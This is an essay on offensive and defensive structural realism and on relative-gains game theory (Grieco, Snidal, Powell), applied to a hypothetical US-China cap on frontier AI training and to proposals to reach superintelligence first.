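# Structural realism and relative gains in the competition over transformative AI

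## Anarchy, self-help and the two schools of structural realism

Structural realism, or neorealism, is a theory of international relations that explains competition among great powers by their circumstances, above all the absence of any authority over them, rather than by the character of their leaders or peoples. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and two schools have since developed from it. Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, hold that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because no smaller amount is safe. Defensive realists, among whom scholars usually count Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, hold that states seek enough power to be secure, because seeking more provokes others.

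Some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic and military power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, the distribution of power among states could shift within years. The two schools disagree about how much power a state needs to be safe, and the answer partly determines whether the United States and China would then race without limit or accept some mutual restraint.

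### From anarchy to balancing

Anarchy here means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder. States trade, sign treaties and keep the peace for decades under anarchy, but no court or police force can make a great power comply.

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, traced conflict to people's desire for scarce things and to an evil born in human nature. In a later article, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz observes that Morgenthau kept returning to human nature even when discussing scarcity. Waltz wanted a theory that would hold whatever people were like. The article uses "neorealism" and "structural realism" interchangeably.

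According to Mearsheimer's summary in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumes only that states are the key actors, with no authority above them, and that their primary motive is to survive. Under this anarchy, a state has no protector and must provide for its own security, a rule known as self-help. States that ignore the rule tend to suffer for it, and others copy the states that do well. Waltz borrowed this step from economics. In a market, firms that fail to cut costs go out of business, so the survivors end up looking alike even though no one ordered them to cut costs.

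Self-help leads states to balance against a state that might become dominant. Waltz distinguished internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own weapons or economy, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. He argued that weaker states have reason to side against the strongest state rather than join it, because it threatens them. By contrast, the losers of a party leadership contest rally to the winner because they have lost a job and not their lives. Waltz's argument requires only anarchy and states that wish to survive, so balances of power can keep forming even if no government wants one.

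Many readers have claimed more for the theory than Waltz did. He meant it to explain recurring outcomes, such as the formation of balances of power, and denied that it could explain a particular state's foreign policy in a given year. Predicting what Washington or Beijing will do about AI therefore requires one of the more specific versions that followed.

Waltz's argument also implies that a state may turn down a deal that benefits it if another state would gain more and could use the difference against it. Suppose that two bakeries on one street consider sharing a delivery van, which would earn the first an extra £100 a week and the second an extra £300. These are their absolute gains, measured against having no agreement. Realists use "relative gains" for the comparison between the two, in which the first bakery gains £200 less than the second. If the second bakery could use that difference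 to undercut the first until it closed, the first would have good reason to turn down the £100 a week. If the bakeries were in different towns, the first could accept the money and ignore the difference.

Waltz thought that insecure states offered a deal that benefits both sides usually have to ask "Who will gain more?", because a rival may turn its extra gain into weapons. They also worry about depending on goods that the rival could withhold. Game theorists later worked out when a difference in gains is large and usable enough to prevent a deal.

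### Mearsheimer's case for seeking more

Mearsheimer gave offensive realism its fullest statement in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He still argues from the same five assumptions, which he went through again in Athens on 2 June 2026, in a lecture entitled *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*:

1. States are the principal actors, and no higher authority stands above them.
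2. Every state has some offensive military capability.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is the principal goal of states.
5. States are rational: they calculate how to survive.

Mearsheimer combines these assumptions to explain why states behave aggressively, though none of them is about aggression. If a neighbour has forces that can attack, and nobody can know what its government will want in twenty years, a careful state has to allow for the worst. Mearsheimer recalls that when he served in US Air Force intelligence, analysts could count Soviet missiles and armoured divisions quite accurately but never agreed on what Moscow intended. The fear is worse because a state in trouble has no protector to call on. States therefore watch one another's capabilities and discount one another's words, which is why Mearsheimer thinks that Deng Xiaoping's policy of growing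 rich while talking softly could not have reassured Washington for long.

Waltz could agree with nearly everything up to this point, but he and Mearsheimer disagree about when a state can stop seeking more power. Mearsheimer holds that nobody can work out how large a margin of power is enough today, let alone after two decades of uneven economic growth. Nor can a state count on others to contain an aggressor, since each would prefer to leave the job to somebody else, a habit realists call buck-passing. Stopping early is therefore risky. The safest position is hegemony, in which a state is the only great power in the system, and Mearsheimer concludes that only a misguided state would pass up the chance of it. In *A Calculus of Power*, a review of the book, Gowan spells out the implication that a great power that fails to pursue hegemony rationally will eventually put its own survival at risk.

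This claim is about what states do when they have the opportunity, and critics sometimes overstate it. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, points out that Mearsheimer does not argue that all states seek hegemony all the time. Most states lack the means, and they could lose the power they already have in a failed bid. Offensive realism predicts that a state will hold back if it expects to lose by expanding, and will expand if it can safely gain.

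Mearsheimer also argues that even the strongest state can dominate only its own region, not the world, because armies struggle to cross an ocean and attack a defended shore (he calls this the stopping power of water) and because rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 2001 he allowed one exception, a state with clear nuclear superiority over all others. Whether AI could create such a state is disputed. The best a great power can otherwise do is dominate its own region and prevent any other state from dominating another. In his account, the United States has achieved this position in the Western Hemisphere. The 2014 edition of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* applies the argument to Asia and predicts that China will try to dominate the region and the United States will go to great lengths to stop it.

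The regional limit has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. In *The Poster Child for Offensive Realism*, Christopher Layne (2002–03) asked why water should stop the United States from dominating distant regions if it does not stop a distant rival from threatening the United States. Transformative AI makes his question harder to dismiss. The limit rests largely on the difficulty of moving soldiers and supplies across oceans. Occupying territory would still require both, but cyberattacks do not, and other kinds of coercion that rely on AI might not either. If AI let a state coerce distant rivals in these ways, preventing global hegemony would depend mostly on the threat of nuclear retaliation, whereas Mearsheimer relies on both nuclear weapons and oceans.

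### The defensive reply

Defensive realists accept anarchy, self-help and the priority of survival, but deny that maximising power follows from them. For Waltz, power is a means, and a state can have too much of it as well as too little. A weak state may tempt an attacker, but one that grows too strong frightens others into arming and combining against it, and may end up less safe than it began. He wrote in 1979 that the first concern of states is "not to maximize power but to maintain their ...". Japan's expansion after 1931 is a standard example, because its conquests brought together a coalition that destroyed the empire.

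Even so, Waltz's "enough" means more than parity. As Mearsheimer reads him in *Reckless States and Realism*, states aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, since a modest advantage improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing it. A government that wants to stay a little ahead in AI is thus behaving as both schools would expect. They begin to disagree when it is already ahead and could go much further.

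Robert Jervis explained why the pressure to compete varies. His article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) develops an idea John Herz named around 1950, that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, even if it doesn't want to attack anyone. Jervis argued that two conditions determine how severe this dilemma is.

One condition is the balance between offence and defence. If a state can offset each dollar of a rival's attacking forces with fifty cents of defence, two states with equal budgets can both be secure. If offsetting that dollar takes two dollars, they cannot both be secure, and each has to outspend the other to feel safe. An offensive advantage also favours whoever strikes first, so in a crisis a government may attack merely because it expects to be attacked. The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive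 ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons. Otherwise, rivals cannot infer its intentions from what it buys and have to prepare for the worst.

Jervis combined the conditions into four possible worlds. The most dangerous is where attack has the advantage and weapons are indistinguishable, because a state that wants only to be left alone has to arm like an aggressor. If defence has the advantage but weapons still look alike, the dilemma remains, though states can usually find a level of arms that satisfies all of them. If attack has the advantage but weapons can be told apart, peaceful states can identify one another and get some warning of an aggressor. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and everyone can see which weapons are defensive, so anarchy hardly matters.

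Charles Glaser extended this argument in *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), which held that cooperation can be a state's best form of self-help, whereas realists had tended to equate self-help with competition. A state that is unsure of winning an arms race may be safer with an agreement that fixes both sides at equal levels. Winning can also be dangerous, because a frightened rival may take risks that a secure one would not. A state should therefore sometimes want its adversary to feel more secure, which is nearly the opposite of a general fear of relative gains. Glaser also thought that a state could give its rival some evidence that it is not greedy by accepting limits that a greedy state would refuse.

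In his account, cooperation is not always wise, because a partner may cheat and a state has to weigh the damage from cheating against the damage from racing. This comparison favors an agreement when the state can detect a violation early and catch up quickly, but favors racing when a short period of undetected cheating would be decisive.

The two schools draw opposite lessons from the same uncertainty. Mearsheimer reasons that a state must prepare for bad intentions because it cannot know a rival's real ones, while Glaser reasons that the rival may be seeking only security, so treating it as an enemy could make it one. In a related objection, Glenn Snyder's *Mearsheimer's World* (2002) argues that if every great power is out to expand, their fear of one another is justified and there is no tragic misunderstanding left to explain. Mearsheimer has long doubted that anyone can measure the balance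 of offence and defence, because most weapons serve both purposes. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), he argued that it is close to circular to claim that wars start when offence has the advantage.

That doubt has force when applied to AI. Software that finds flaws in a computer network is useful both to attackers and to those repairing it, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whichever side it serves. This does not refute the defensive school, but it suggests that AI may belong in one of Jervis's two more troubled worlds, where offensive and defensive weapons are indistinguishable. If AI also favours attack, defensive realists should expect something close to the race that Mearsheimer predicts.

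### The theory in 2026

Mearsheimer (2026) restated his position in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, published in the summer issue of *International Security*. The article covers great-power competition over the past 226 years and looks ahead fifty more. According to the summary that India's World published under the same title, he argues that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" and divides the modern era into four periods: multipolarity until 1945, with nine great-power wars; the bipolar Cold War; a unipolar moment from 1992 to 2016; and a new multipolarity since 2017. He ranks the United States first, China a close second and Russia a distinctly weaker third. He expects those three to remain the great powers until 2076 and thinks at least one major crisis between the United States and China is likely in that time.

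The article's abstract, the India's World summary and Mearsheimer's own description in *International Security @ 50* do not mention AI, though the full 48-page article may. The reasoning that India's World reports is still relevant to AI. Mearsheimer expects China not to overtake the United States by 2076, partly because China's population is shrinking and ageing while the United States can add people through immigration. That forecast assumes that wealth will continue to depend on the number of workers. AI that could do much of their work would weaken that link, and could change the ranking in either direction.

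Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that changes in weaponry happen within the international system and leave realism's explanatory power intact. He thought only a change of the system itself would require new thinking about how states behave. By that standard, AI is another source of capability, however large, and does not make the theory obsolete as long as states control it and nobody rules over them.

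### What the two schools predict about AI

Realists concede that their theory can fail in a given case. Mearsheimer told his Athens audience that theories simplify, that he leaves domestic politics on "the cutting room floor", and that his own book with Stephen Walt on the Israel lobby contradicts his theory. Neoclassical realists include domestic politics, arguing that structural pressure affects policy only through leaders' perceptions, institutions and domestic interests. US policy toward China after the Cold War is a larger exception. Mearsheimer wanted Washington to keep China "as weak as possible", but successive governments helped it grow rich, which he attributes to the liberal theories then in fashion. He may be right. But if every generous policy counts as a mistake and every harsh one as confirmation, no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test has to fix the predictions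 in advance and count the generous policy as a failed prediction.

It also has to look for behaviour on which the schools differ. A race alone is not enough, because both schools can explain one. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described the AI competition between the two superpowers as barely controlled, and in June 2026 he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between them. Mearsheimer would expect such a race at any time, and Jervis would expect one if governments believe that AI favours attack and cannot tell a rival's defensive systems from its offensive ones.

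The behaviour of a state that holds a lead would be more telling evidence. If it could safely extend the lead but chooses not to, or accepts equal limits in a race it expects to win, that would count against offensive realism. If it keeps pressing after rivals have offered limits that it could verify and it has good reason to think itself secure, that would count against defensive realism. Changes in policy over time would also be evidence, because defensive realists expect policy to soften when inspection improves or defence gets cheaper, whereas offensive realists expect such changes to make little difference unless they alter who stands to gain.

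The table's entries are inferences from each school's general reasoning, not forecasts about AI that Waltz or Mearsheimer made. "Compute" means the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival.

| Observable behaviour | Offensive realism | Defensive realism |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI capability a state seeks | As large a lead as it can get at acceptable risk. Being ahead is no reason to slow down, and a state that sees a chance of decisive strategic advantage tries to take it. | Enough to keep rivals from conquering or coercing it, perhaps with a modest lead. It holds back from further gains that would frighten rivals more than they would protect it. |
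| Whether it denies inputs to rivals | Broadly. It withholds compute and other inputs, including those with mainly civilian uses, wherever denial hurts the rival more than itself. | Narrowly. It withholds inputs with clear military uses and permits other trade, especially where a wider ban would look like an attempt to cripple the rival or would speed up the rival's own production. |
| How it treats offers of mutual limits | It accepts limits that preserve or improve its relative position and refuses equal limits when it expects to win the race. It suspects that a rival's offer is a way to catch up. | It accepts limits, including equal ones, when racing looks riskier than the rival's cheating and it could detect cheating in time to respond. It may offer restraint first to show that its aims are defensive. |
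| How rivals answer a leader | Capable rivals try to overtake the leader, whatever it promises. Other states leave the cost of containing it to someone else until it threatens to dominate their region. | Rivals balance through their own programmes and through alliances. They respond more strongly as the leader grows more threatening, and ease off if it gives credible reassurance. |

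## When concern for relative gains blocks a deal between two AI powers

Suppose two states, A and B, consider a mutual cap on frontier training, under which neither may train an AI model with more than an agreed amount of compute. Both would save money, run less risk of an accident with a system that nobody fully understands, and have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other. But B might have more factories and offices ready to use existing models, and so profit more from a period when nobody builds better ones. A then has to decide whether to sign a deal that benefits it but benefits B more.

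Joseph Grieco, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell built models of this kind of choice around 1990, but they disagreed about where the concern for relative gains comes from. Grieco treated it as part of what states want. Snidal accepted that for the sake of argument and examined how much it matters in different games and with different numbers of states. Powell assumed that states care only about their own payoffs and asked when the threat of force would make them act as if they cared about the gap between their payoffs. All payoffs given for the cap are illustrative. Their units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured such values for AI.

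### Grieco's sensitivity to gaps

Grieco (1988) wrote *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* against the liberal institutionalists, who accept that anarchy makes cooperation harder but argue that international institutions can help states to achieve it. Their main worry was cheating. Grieco thought that they had overlooked another obstacle, because a partner that keeps every promise may still gain more from the deal and become more dangerous. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care most about preventing others from improving their relative capabilities. His formula for what a state gets from a deal is:

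U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is 0, the state ignores the gap. If k is 1, each unit of the partner's lead cancels one unit of the state's own payoff. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security rather than prosperity, when the state's power is declining, and when gains convert easily into capabilities.

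Suppose racing is worth 5 to each state, while the cap is worth 8 to A and 11 to B. A's utility under the cap is 8 − 3k, where k is its sensitivity to the gap. A accepts if this is at least 5, so k must be at most 1. B accepts at any k because the gap is in its favour. If the two could split the same total evenly, each would get 9.5 and both would accept at any k.

Grieco leaves out the essential comparison between a deal and its alternative, which for AI powers is racing. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objects that a state should judge a deal against what it expects to happen without one. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will still sign if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Lieshout also shows that the formula allows some deals ruled out by Grieco's prose, in which states refuse whenever a partner gains more.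 In Lieshout's example, one state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. With k at 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7(60 − 25) = 0.5, so it still comes out slightly ahead.

Lieshout's objection has a further consequence for AI if the race is uneven. Suppose A expects to win by 7 to 3. Racing is then worth 7 + 4k to A, because A values its lead of 4 as well as its payoff of 7. A will accept the equal cap of 9.5 each only if k is 0.625 or less, so the more it cares about relative gains, the less willing it is to accept equal terms. B, which expects to lose, would accept the equal cap at any k, and would even accept 8 against A's 11. A cap that gave A 11.5 and B 7.5 would keep the gap at 4, and both states would prefer it to racing at every value of k. The Open University's *China and the USA* similarly concludes that states that look only at relative capabilities will jointly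 agree only to changes that maintain their existing relative position.

The two governments can accept those terms only if they agree about who is ahead. If each believes it would win the race by 7 to 3 and is very sensitive to gaps, each will hold out for close to 11.5. Together they would demand about 23 units from a cap that yields only 19. Such a mismatch is quite likely with AI, because a government can count its rival's known data centres but knows less about the rival's unreleased models or how well the rival's armed forces use them.

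### Snidal's games and the third state

In Grieco's formula a state compares one fixed outcome with another. Snidal (1991) looked at how concern for relative gains changes the choices that states make when each has to anticipate the other. In his version,

U = (1 − r)·own + r·(own − other)

where r runs from 0, for a state that cares only about its own payoff, to 1, for a state that cares only about the difference. The expression simplifies to own − r·other.

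Each state now chooses whether to observe the cap or race. Before any concern for the gap, each gets 4 if both observe the cap and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The table shows A's utility at three values of r.

| Outcome | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both observe the cap | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A races, B observes the cap | 3 | 3 | 3 |
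| A observes the cap, B races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

When r is 0, the states are in a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though each can catch a hare alone. If A expects B to observe the cap, A does best by observing it too, because it gets 4 rather than 3. If A expects B to race, it does best by racing, because it gets 2 rather than 0. Cooperation can therefore fail only through mistrust, and evidence that B is observing the cap would be enough to keep A to it.

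At r = 0.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A now does better by racing whatever B does, getting 3 rather than 2 if B observes the cap and 1 rather than −1.5 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although joint restraint would have given each of them 2. Reassurance no longer works, because A would race even if it were certain of B's restraint. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once r exceeds 0.25, because the 3 from racing alone is then greater than the 4(1 − r) from joint restraint. At r = 1, one state's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no reason to cooperate.

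The threshold is low partly because racing alone is worth nearly as much as joint restraint in this example. If a shared risk of losing control of AI cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, the game would stop being a stag hunt only if r exceeded 0.5. Snidal thought concern for relative gains matters much less when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, but he conceded that it does impede cooperation when there are only two states.

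Snidal's larger point was that when there are more than two states, even those that care only about their relative position can have strong reasons to cooperate with some rivals in order to get ahead of others. In the hardest case for cooperation, there are only two states, both with r = 1, and a deal would give each of them 3. Neither would gain on the other, so the deal is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to each and they have no reason to sign. Suppose there is also a third state, C, which is outside the deal and gets nothing. If A compares itself with the average of the other two, the deal is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to A, because it leaves A level with B and ahead of C. With ten states and the same two signatories, it would be worth about 2.7. Snidal concluded that relative gains could not sustain the general realist case against cooperation, although they might affect cooperation where a few states dominate.

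This result fits a trade agreement better than a cap on AI. The gains from trade go to the members, whereas a cap restricts the members and leaves outsiders free to train whatever they like. If C kept training and gained 5 while A and B gained 3 each, A's comparison would be 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than no deal. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar danger in regulation, where states with looser rules might gain a competitive edge and draw others into a race to the bottom. A third state weakens the concern for relative gains only if the deal leaves it behind, or at least does not help it catch up.

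Averaging also assumes that A fears B and C equally. If A gives B nine-tenths of the weight in its comparison and C one-tenth, the original deal is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 to A, close to the two-state result. The existence of nearly two hundred other states does little to ease the problem between the United States and China if each sees only the other as able to threaten it.

### Powell and the use of force

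Powell (1991) objected to treating concern for relative gains as one of states' goals. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains his reasoning by comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or one of a thousand competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to differences in its market. Scholars of international relations had instead given states different preferences and argued about which were right. Powell kept these preferences fixed. States in his model care only about their own payoffs, but they may have to fight, and a rival's gains now can improve its chances in a later war.

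In a simplified version, two states split a prize worth 1 equally. Either can attack to try to take everything. If p is the attacker's chance of winning and c is what it loses by fighting, an attack is worth p − c on average, so attacking is better than keeping half only if p − c is greater than 0.5.

Suppose that an unequal cap would raise B's chance of winning to 0.7. If fighting would reduce B's payoff by 0.1, attacking is worth 0.6 to B, more than the half it already has. A can foresee this and refuses the cap, even though it doesn't care about the gap in gains for its own sake. If fighting would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, the same gap is harmless. Attacking is then worth only 0.4, so B stays at peace, and A can take its own gains and ignore B's larger ones.

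Partial deals are also possible in the model. If attacking cost 0.1, B would not profit from an attack under a cap that raised its chance of winning only to 0.6. The states could therefore narrow the terms, or compensate A, until B had nothing to gain by attacking. How narrow the terms must be depends on how much a larger share of the gains raises a state's chance of winning. If each side's chance equalled its share, the split of 11 to 8 would give B a chance of about 0.58, and an attack would pay only if it cost less than 8 per cent of the prize.

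Lieshout's objection applies here too. Refusing the cap does not protect A if B would gain even more military advantage from an unlimited race. Fear of a stronger B is a reason for A to reject a deal only if the deal would make B stronger relative to A than racing would.

B may also gain without fighting. Once an attack is worth 0.6 to it, B can demand a share of at least 0.6, and A would be better off conceding it than fighting for an average return of 0.3 minus its own costs. A government might therefore worry about relative gains even if it thought war very unlikely, because it expected to concede under threat. In this simplified model, though, the threat is credible only if B would gain by attacking, which it would not if fighting costs 0.3.

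### The exchange of 1993

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco criticized Snidal's and Powell's models, and both men replied. Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid confronting the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but argued that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

Grieco's objection to Snidal has some merit for AI, because much depends on what the third state does and how much others fear it. Snidal's arithmetic is sound, but his optimism about cooperation requires several rivals of comparable power. If the United States and China remain well ahead of everyone else, his concession that relative gains can block cooperation between two states may matter more than his main result.

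Grieco's complaint against Powell is harder to settle. States can lose independence without being invaded. A country whose companies, hospitals and government offices depended on a rival's AI systems would have to consider what might happen if the rival withdrew them or used them to spy. The rival would lose far less by applying such pressure than by fighting a war. One could widen Powell's c to cover any form of coercion. That would keep the logic of his model but concede much of Grieco's point. The question would then be which kinds of pressure a state can apply with little loss to itself, and whether a lead in AI makes them effective.

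Powell's argument about method was nevertheless stronger. In a 1994 article, he argued that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. States' concern for relative gains depends on how dangerous their surroundings are, so a theory has to explain how strong that concern will be. If an analyst infers k from a government's refusal of a deal, k cannot explain the refusal. Grieco's list of factors that raise k was a start, because an analyst can check most of them before negotiations begin.

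*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and, following R. Harrison Wagner, treats every good worth fighting over as divisible, so that a better deal for one side is always a worse deal for the other. This is true when states divide a fixed benefit, but it overlooks that a deal can increase the benefit. In the first example, moving from racing to the cap raises the total from 10 to 19. A and B compete over how to split that total, but both are worse off if their rivalry prevents the deal.

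### The institutionalist reply

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that states can escape the prisoner's dilemma without an authority above them. If two states expect to meet again, each can make its future cooperation depend on how the other behaves now. Axelrod invited scholars to submit strategies for a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won.

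Two sides can sustain cooperation only if their relationship has no known end. If both know that the game will last exactly three rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, since nothing comes after it. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the second round either, and the same reasoning applies to the first.

With Snidal's payoffs at r = 0.5, whether the cap can hold depends on how much states value future rounds. Joint restraint is worth 2 to each state in every round. A state that cheats gets 3 once, then 1 in every later round if the other state abandons the cap for good. Cheating therefore gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. Let d be the weight a state gives the next round relative to the present one, reflecting both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If d is at least 0.5, the future losses are at least as large as the immediate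 gain, and the cap can hold.

Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder to sustain. At r = 0.75, a cheater gains 2 units and loses only half a unit in each later round, so d has to be at least 0.8 to deter cheating. At r = 1, no amount of patience deters it, because the cheater loses nothing when both sides return to racing. Institutionalists are right that repetition can sustain cooperation, but, as Grieco argues, it works less well the more states care about the gap.

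Keohane added that institutions make reciprocity easier, mainly by giving states better information about one another's conduct. Inspections under an AI cap would provide such information. In the example with r = 0.5, if B needed two rounds instead of one to discover A's cheating, the required d would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71. Faster detection makes a cap possible between governments that are less patient or more frightened.

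After Mearsheimer attacked this school in the 1990s, Keohane and Martin answered him in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that states are self-interested and that no higher authority can enforce their agreements, and they expected cooperation only where states have significant common interests. They also argued that institutions can ease fears about relative gains by helping to assure states that the benefits will even out over time. An AI cap might do this through periodic reviews that adjust the limits if one side pulls ahead.

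Critics find this reply too convenient. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that institutionalists invoke institutions much as realists invoke anarchy, without adequately explaining how they produce the result. It also points out that a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one player can eliminate the other, because the survivor has no later punishment to fear. This second objection is more serious for an AI cap, because reciprocity assumes that a cheated state will still be able to respond. If a few months of secret training could produce a decisive strategic advantage, a next round would be less likely. That would lower d, so the cap would be weakest when the stakes were highest.

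### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

Together, the models and the institutionalist reply suggest that concern for relative gains is most likely to block a deal when there are few contenders, gains are easily turned into power over others, a lead tends to grow, a state can use force without losing much, and cheating is hard to detect. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much more fully than others.

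The competition over transformative AI largely meets the condition of few contenders. Tallberg and colleagues observe that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe dominate AI development. Only the United States and China have companies close to the frontier backed by a superpower's armed forces. Each is the other's main rival, so Snidal's argument that a third state eases concern for relative gains has little force here. Lieshout adds that states are less sensitive to gaps in gains when their capabilities differ greatly, which would make a deal between a superpower and a small state easier than one between two near-equals.

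States can convert gains in AI into military power, but some gains convert faster than others. A model that finds flaws in software has immediate military uses. Turning a stronger economy into a stronger army takes longer, because armed forces have to buy new systems, test them and learn to use them. The type of gain therefore matters as well as its size. Under a cap on frontier training, an unequal gain would come mostly from wider use of existing models, whereas in a race it could come from a new model with military uses that the rival cannot match. A state that worries about its rival turning AI gains into military power may therefore have more reason to fear a race than a cap.

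Whether leads compound is the least settled of the five. A lead of 10 per cent would reach about 76 per cent after five years if it grew by half every year, but would almost disappear if rivals copied enough to halve it every year. Leads could plausibly compound if AI systems come to do much of the research that produces their successors, but published methods, imitation and the movement of skilled people help rivals catch up. Tallberg and colleagues report that some researchers compare AI with steam engines and electricity, which spread widely, while others compare it with nuclear technology, where relative advantages brought large benefits and set off a race. If leads do compound, the leader has a stronger reason to refuse a cap and the laggard a stronger reason to want one.

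Frontier AI least fits the condition that force must do little harm to the side using it, because the rivals have nuclear weapons. If fighting would lose an attacker more than half the value of the prize, p − c cannot exceed 0.5 even for an attacker certain to win, so in Powell's model no lead in AI would make an attack worthwhile. The losses from a nuclear war would probably be far greater than that. The conclusion would change if AI let one side prevent retaliation, but whether it could is disputed. Limited force also does less harm than war. A state that was falling behind could threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects, a possibility that RAND modelled as a game in 2026.

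Verification is poor, though perhaps not hopeless, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model, and better methods can produce a stronger model with the same compute. AI companies also work across several jurisdictions, so a government would have to track what its own firms do abroad. Better inspection would reduce the fear of cheating, but it would not remove Grieco's other fear, that B will keep to the cap and still gain more.

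The combined effect of these conditions depends on whether Powell's or Grieco's model is right. In Powell's model, a gap in gains is harmless if war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, however few the contenders are and however fast leads compound. Grieco would expect two wary rivals to resist an unequal deal even then. At present, Powell seems to have the stronger case where the danger is conquest, and Grieco where it is coercion short of war, which a secure nuclear arsenal may do little to deter.

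### Distinguishing fear from hard bargaining

A government that refuses a deal may simply want better terms, so its refusal is weak evidence that it fears its rival's gains. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) argued that states first have to agree on terms and then have to make the agreement hold. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes enforcement easier, as Axelrod and Keohane had argued, but it makes bargaining harder, because states will live with the terms for years and each has reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon thought this explained the early Cold War arms competition better than existing theories of cooperation did.

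An AI cap would encourage the same behaviour. If A turned down a deal that gave it 8 and B 11, it might fear what B would do with the extra 3, or it might hope to get the 11 for itself. Either way, A would complain that the deal was unfair.

The two motives lead to different choices when A must give up some of its own gain to get equality. Suppose a mediator offers A a choice between the original cap and a weaker one worth 6 to each side. A state that cares only about its own payoff chooses the original cap, which gives it 8, whatever it said during the negotiations. In Grieco's formula, A prefers the equal 6 when k is above about 0.67, giving up 2 units of its own to prevent B from gaining 5 more. In Powell's model, A makes the same sacrifice only if B's larger gain would make force or the threat of it profitable. Accepting a real loss to hold a rival back is therefore better evidence of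 concern for relative gains than merely objecting to the terms.

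## The proposal to reach superintelligence first

A state that expects to win the race has little reason to accept an equal cap on training. Some American officials and writers go further and argue that the United States should reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive task, before China does. Their argument has four steps:

1. The first state to build such AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other.
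2. Its lead will grow, because its AI will help to design the next generation.
3. Rivals will keep trying whatever the leader does.
4. The safest course is therefore to win.

Few people who make this case call themselves realists, but the last two steps follow Mearsheimer's reasoning closely. Offensive realism predicts that a state will act on the argument if it sees a chance of success at acceptable risk.

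The first premise is the most demanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). To impose its will on every rival, a state with a better model would have to build weapons or other means of coercion with it, use them before rivals copied the model, and either prevent nuclear retaliation or be willing to suffer it.

### Who has made the argument

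The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, made the best-known official version of the proposal. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence would surpass AGI. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told them that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was "racing towards AGI".

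The commission's general comparison of the United States and China was not enough to support Helberg's second claim. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission judged them "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. But China could match the United States in many technologies without running a crash programme for AGI.

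Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case in June 2024 in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that automated AI researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and that the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against a rival only slightly behind. He expected the US government to take charge of the effort. He also wanted a comfortable lead so that the leader could use part of it to make its systems safe. He thought that once China saw it would lose, Washington should offer it a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits.

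Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI and co-author of *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), gives more weight to safety. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* summarises his position as building a technological lead over China and then using it to prioritise safety. On this version, the lead would allow the United States to slow down.

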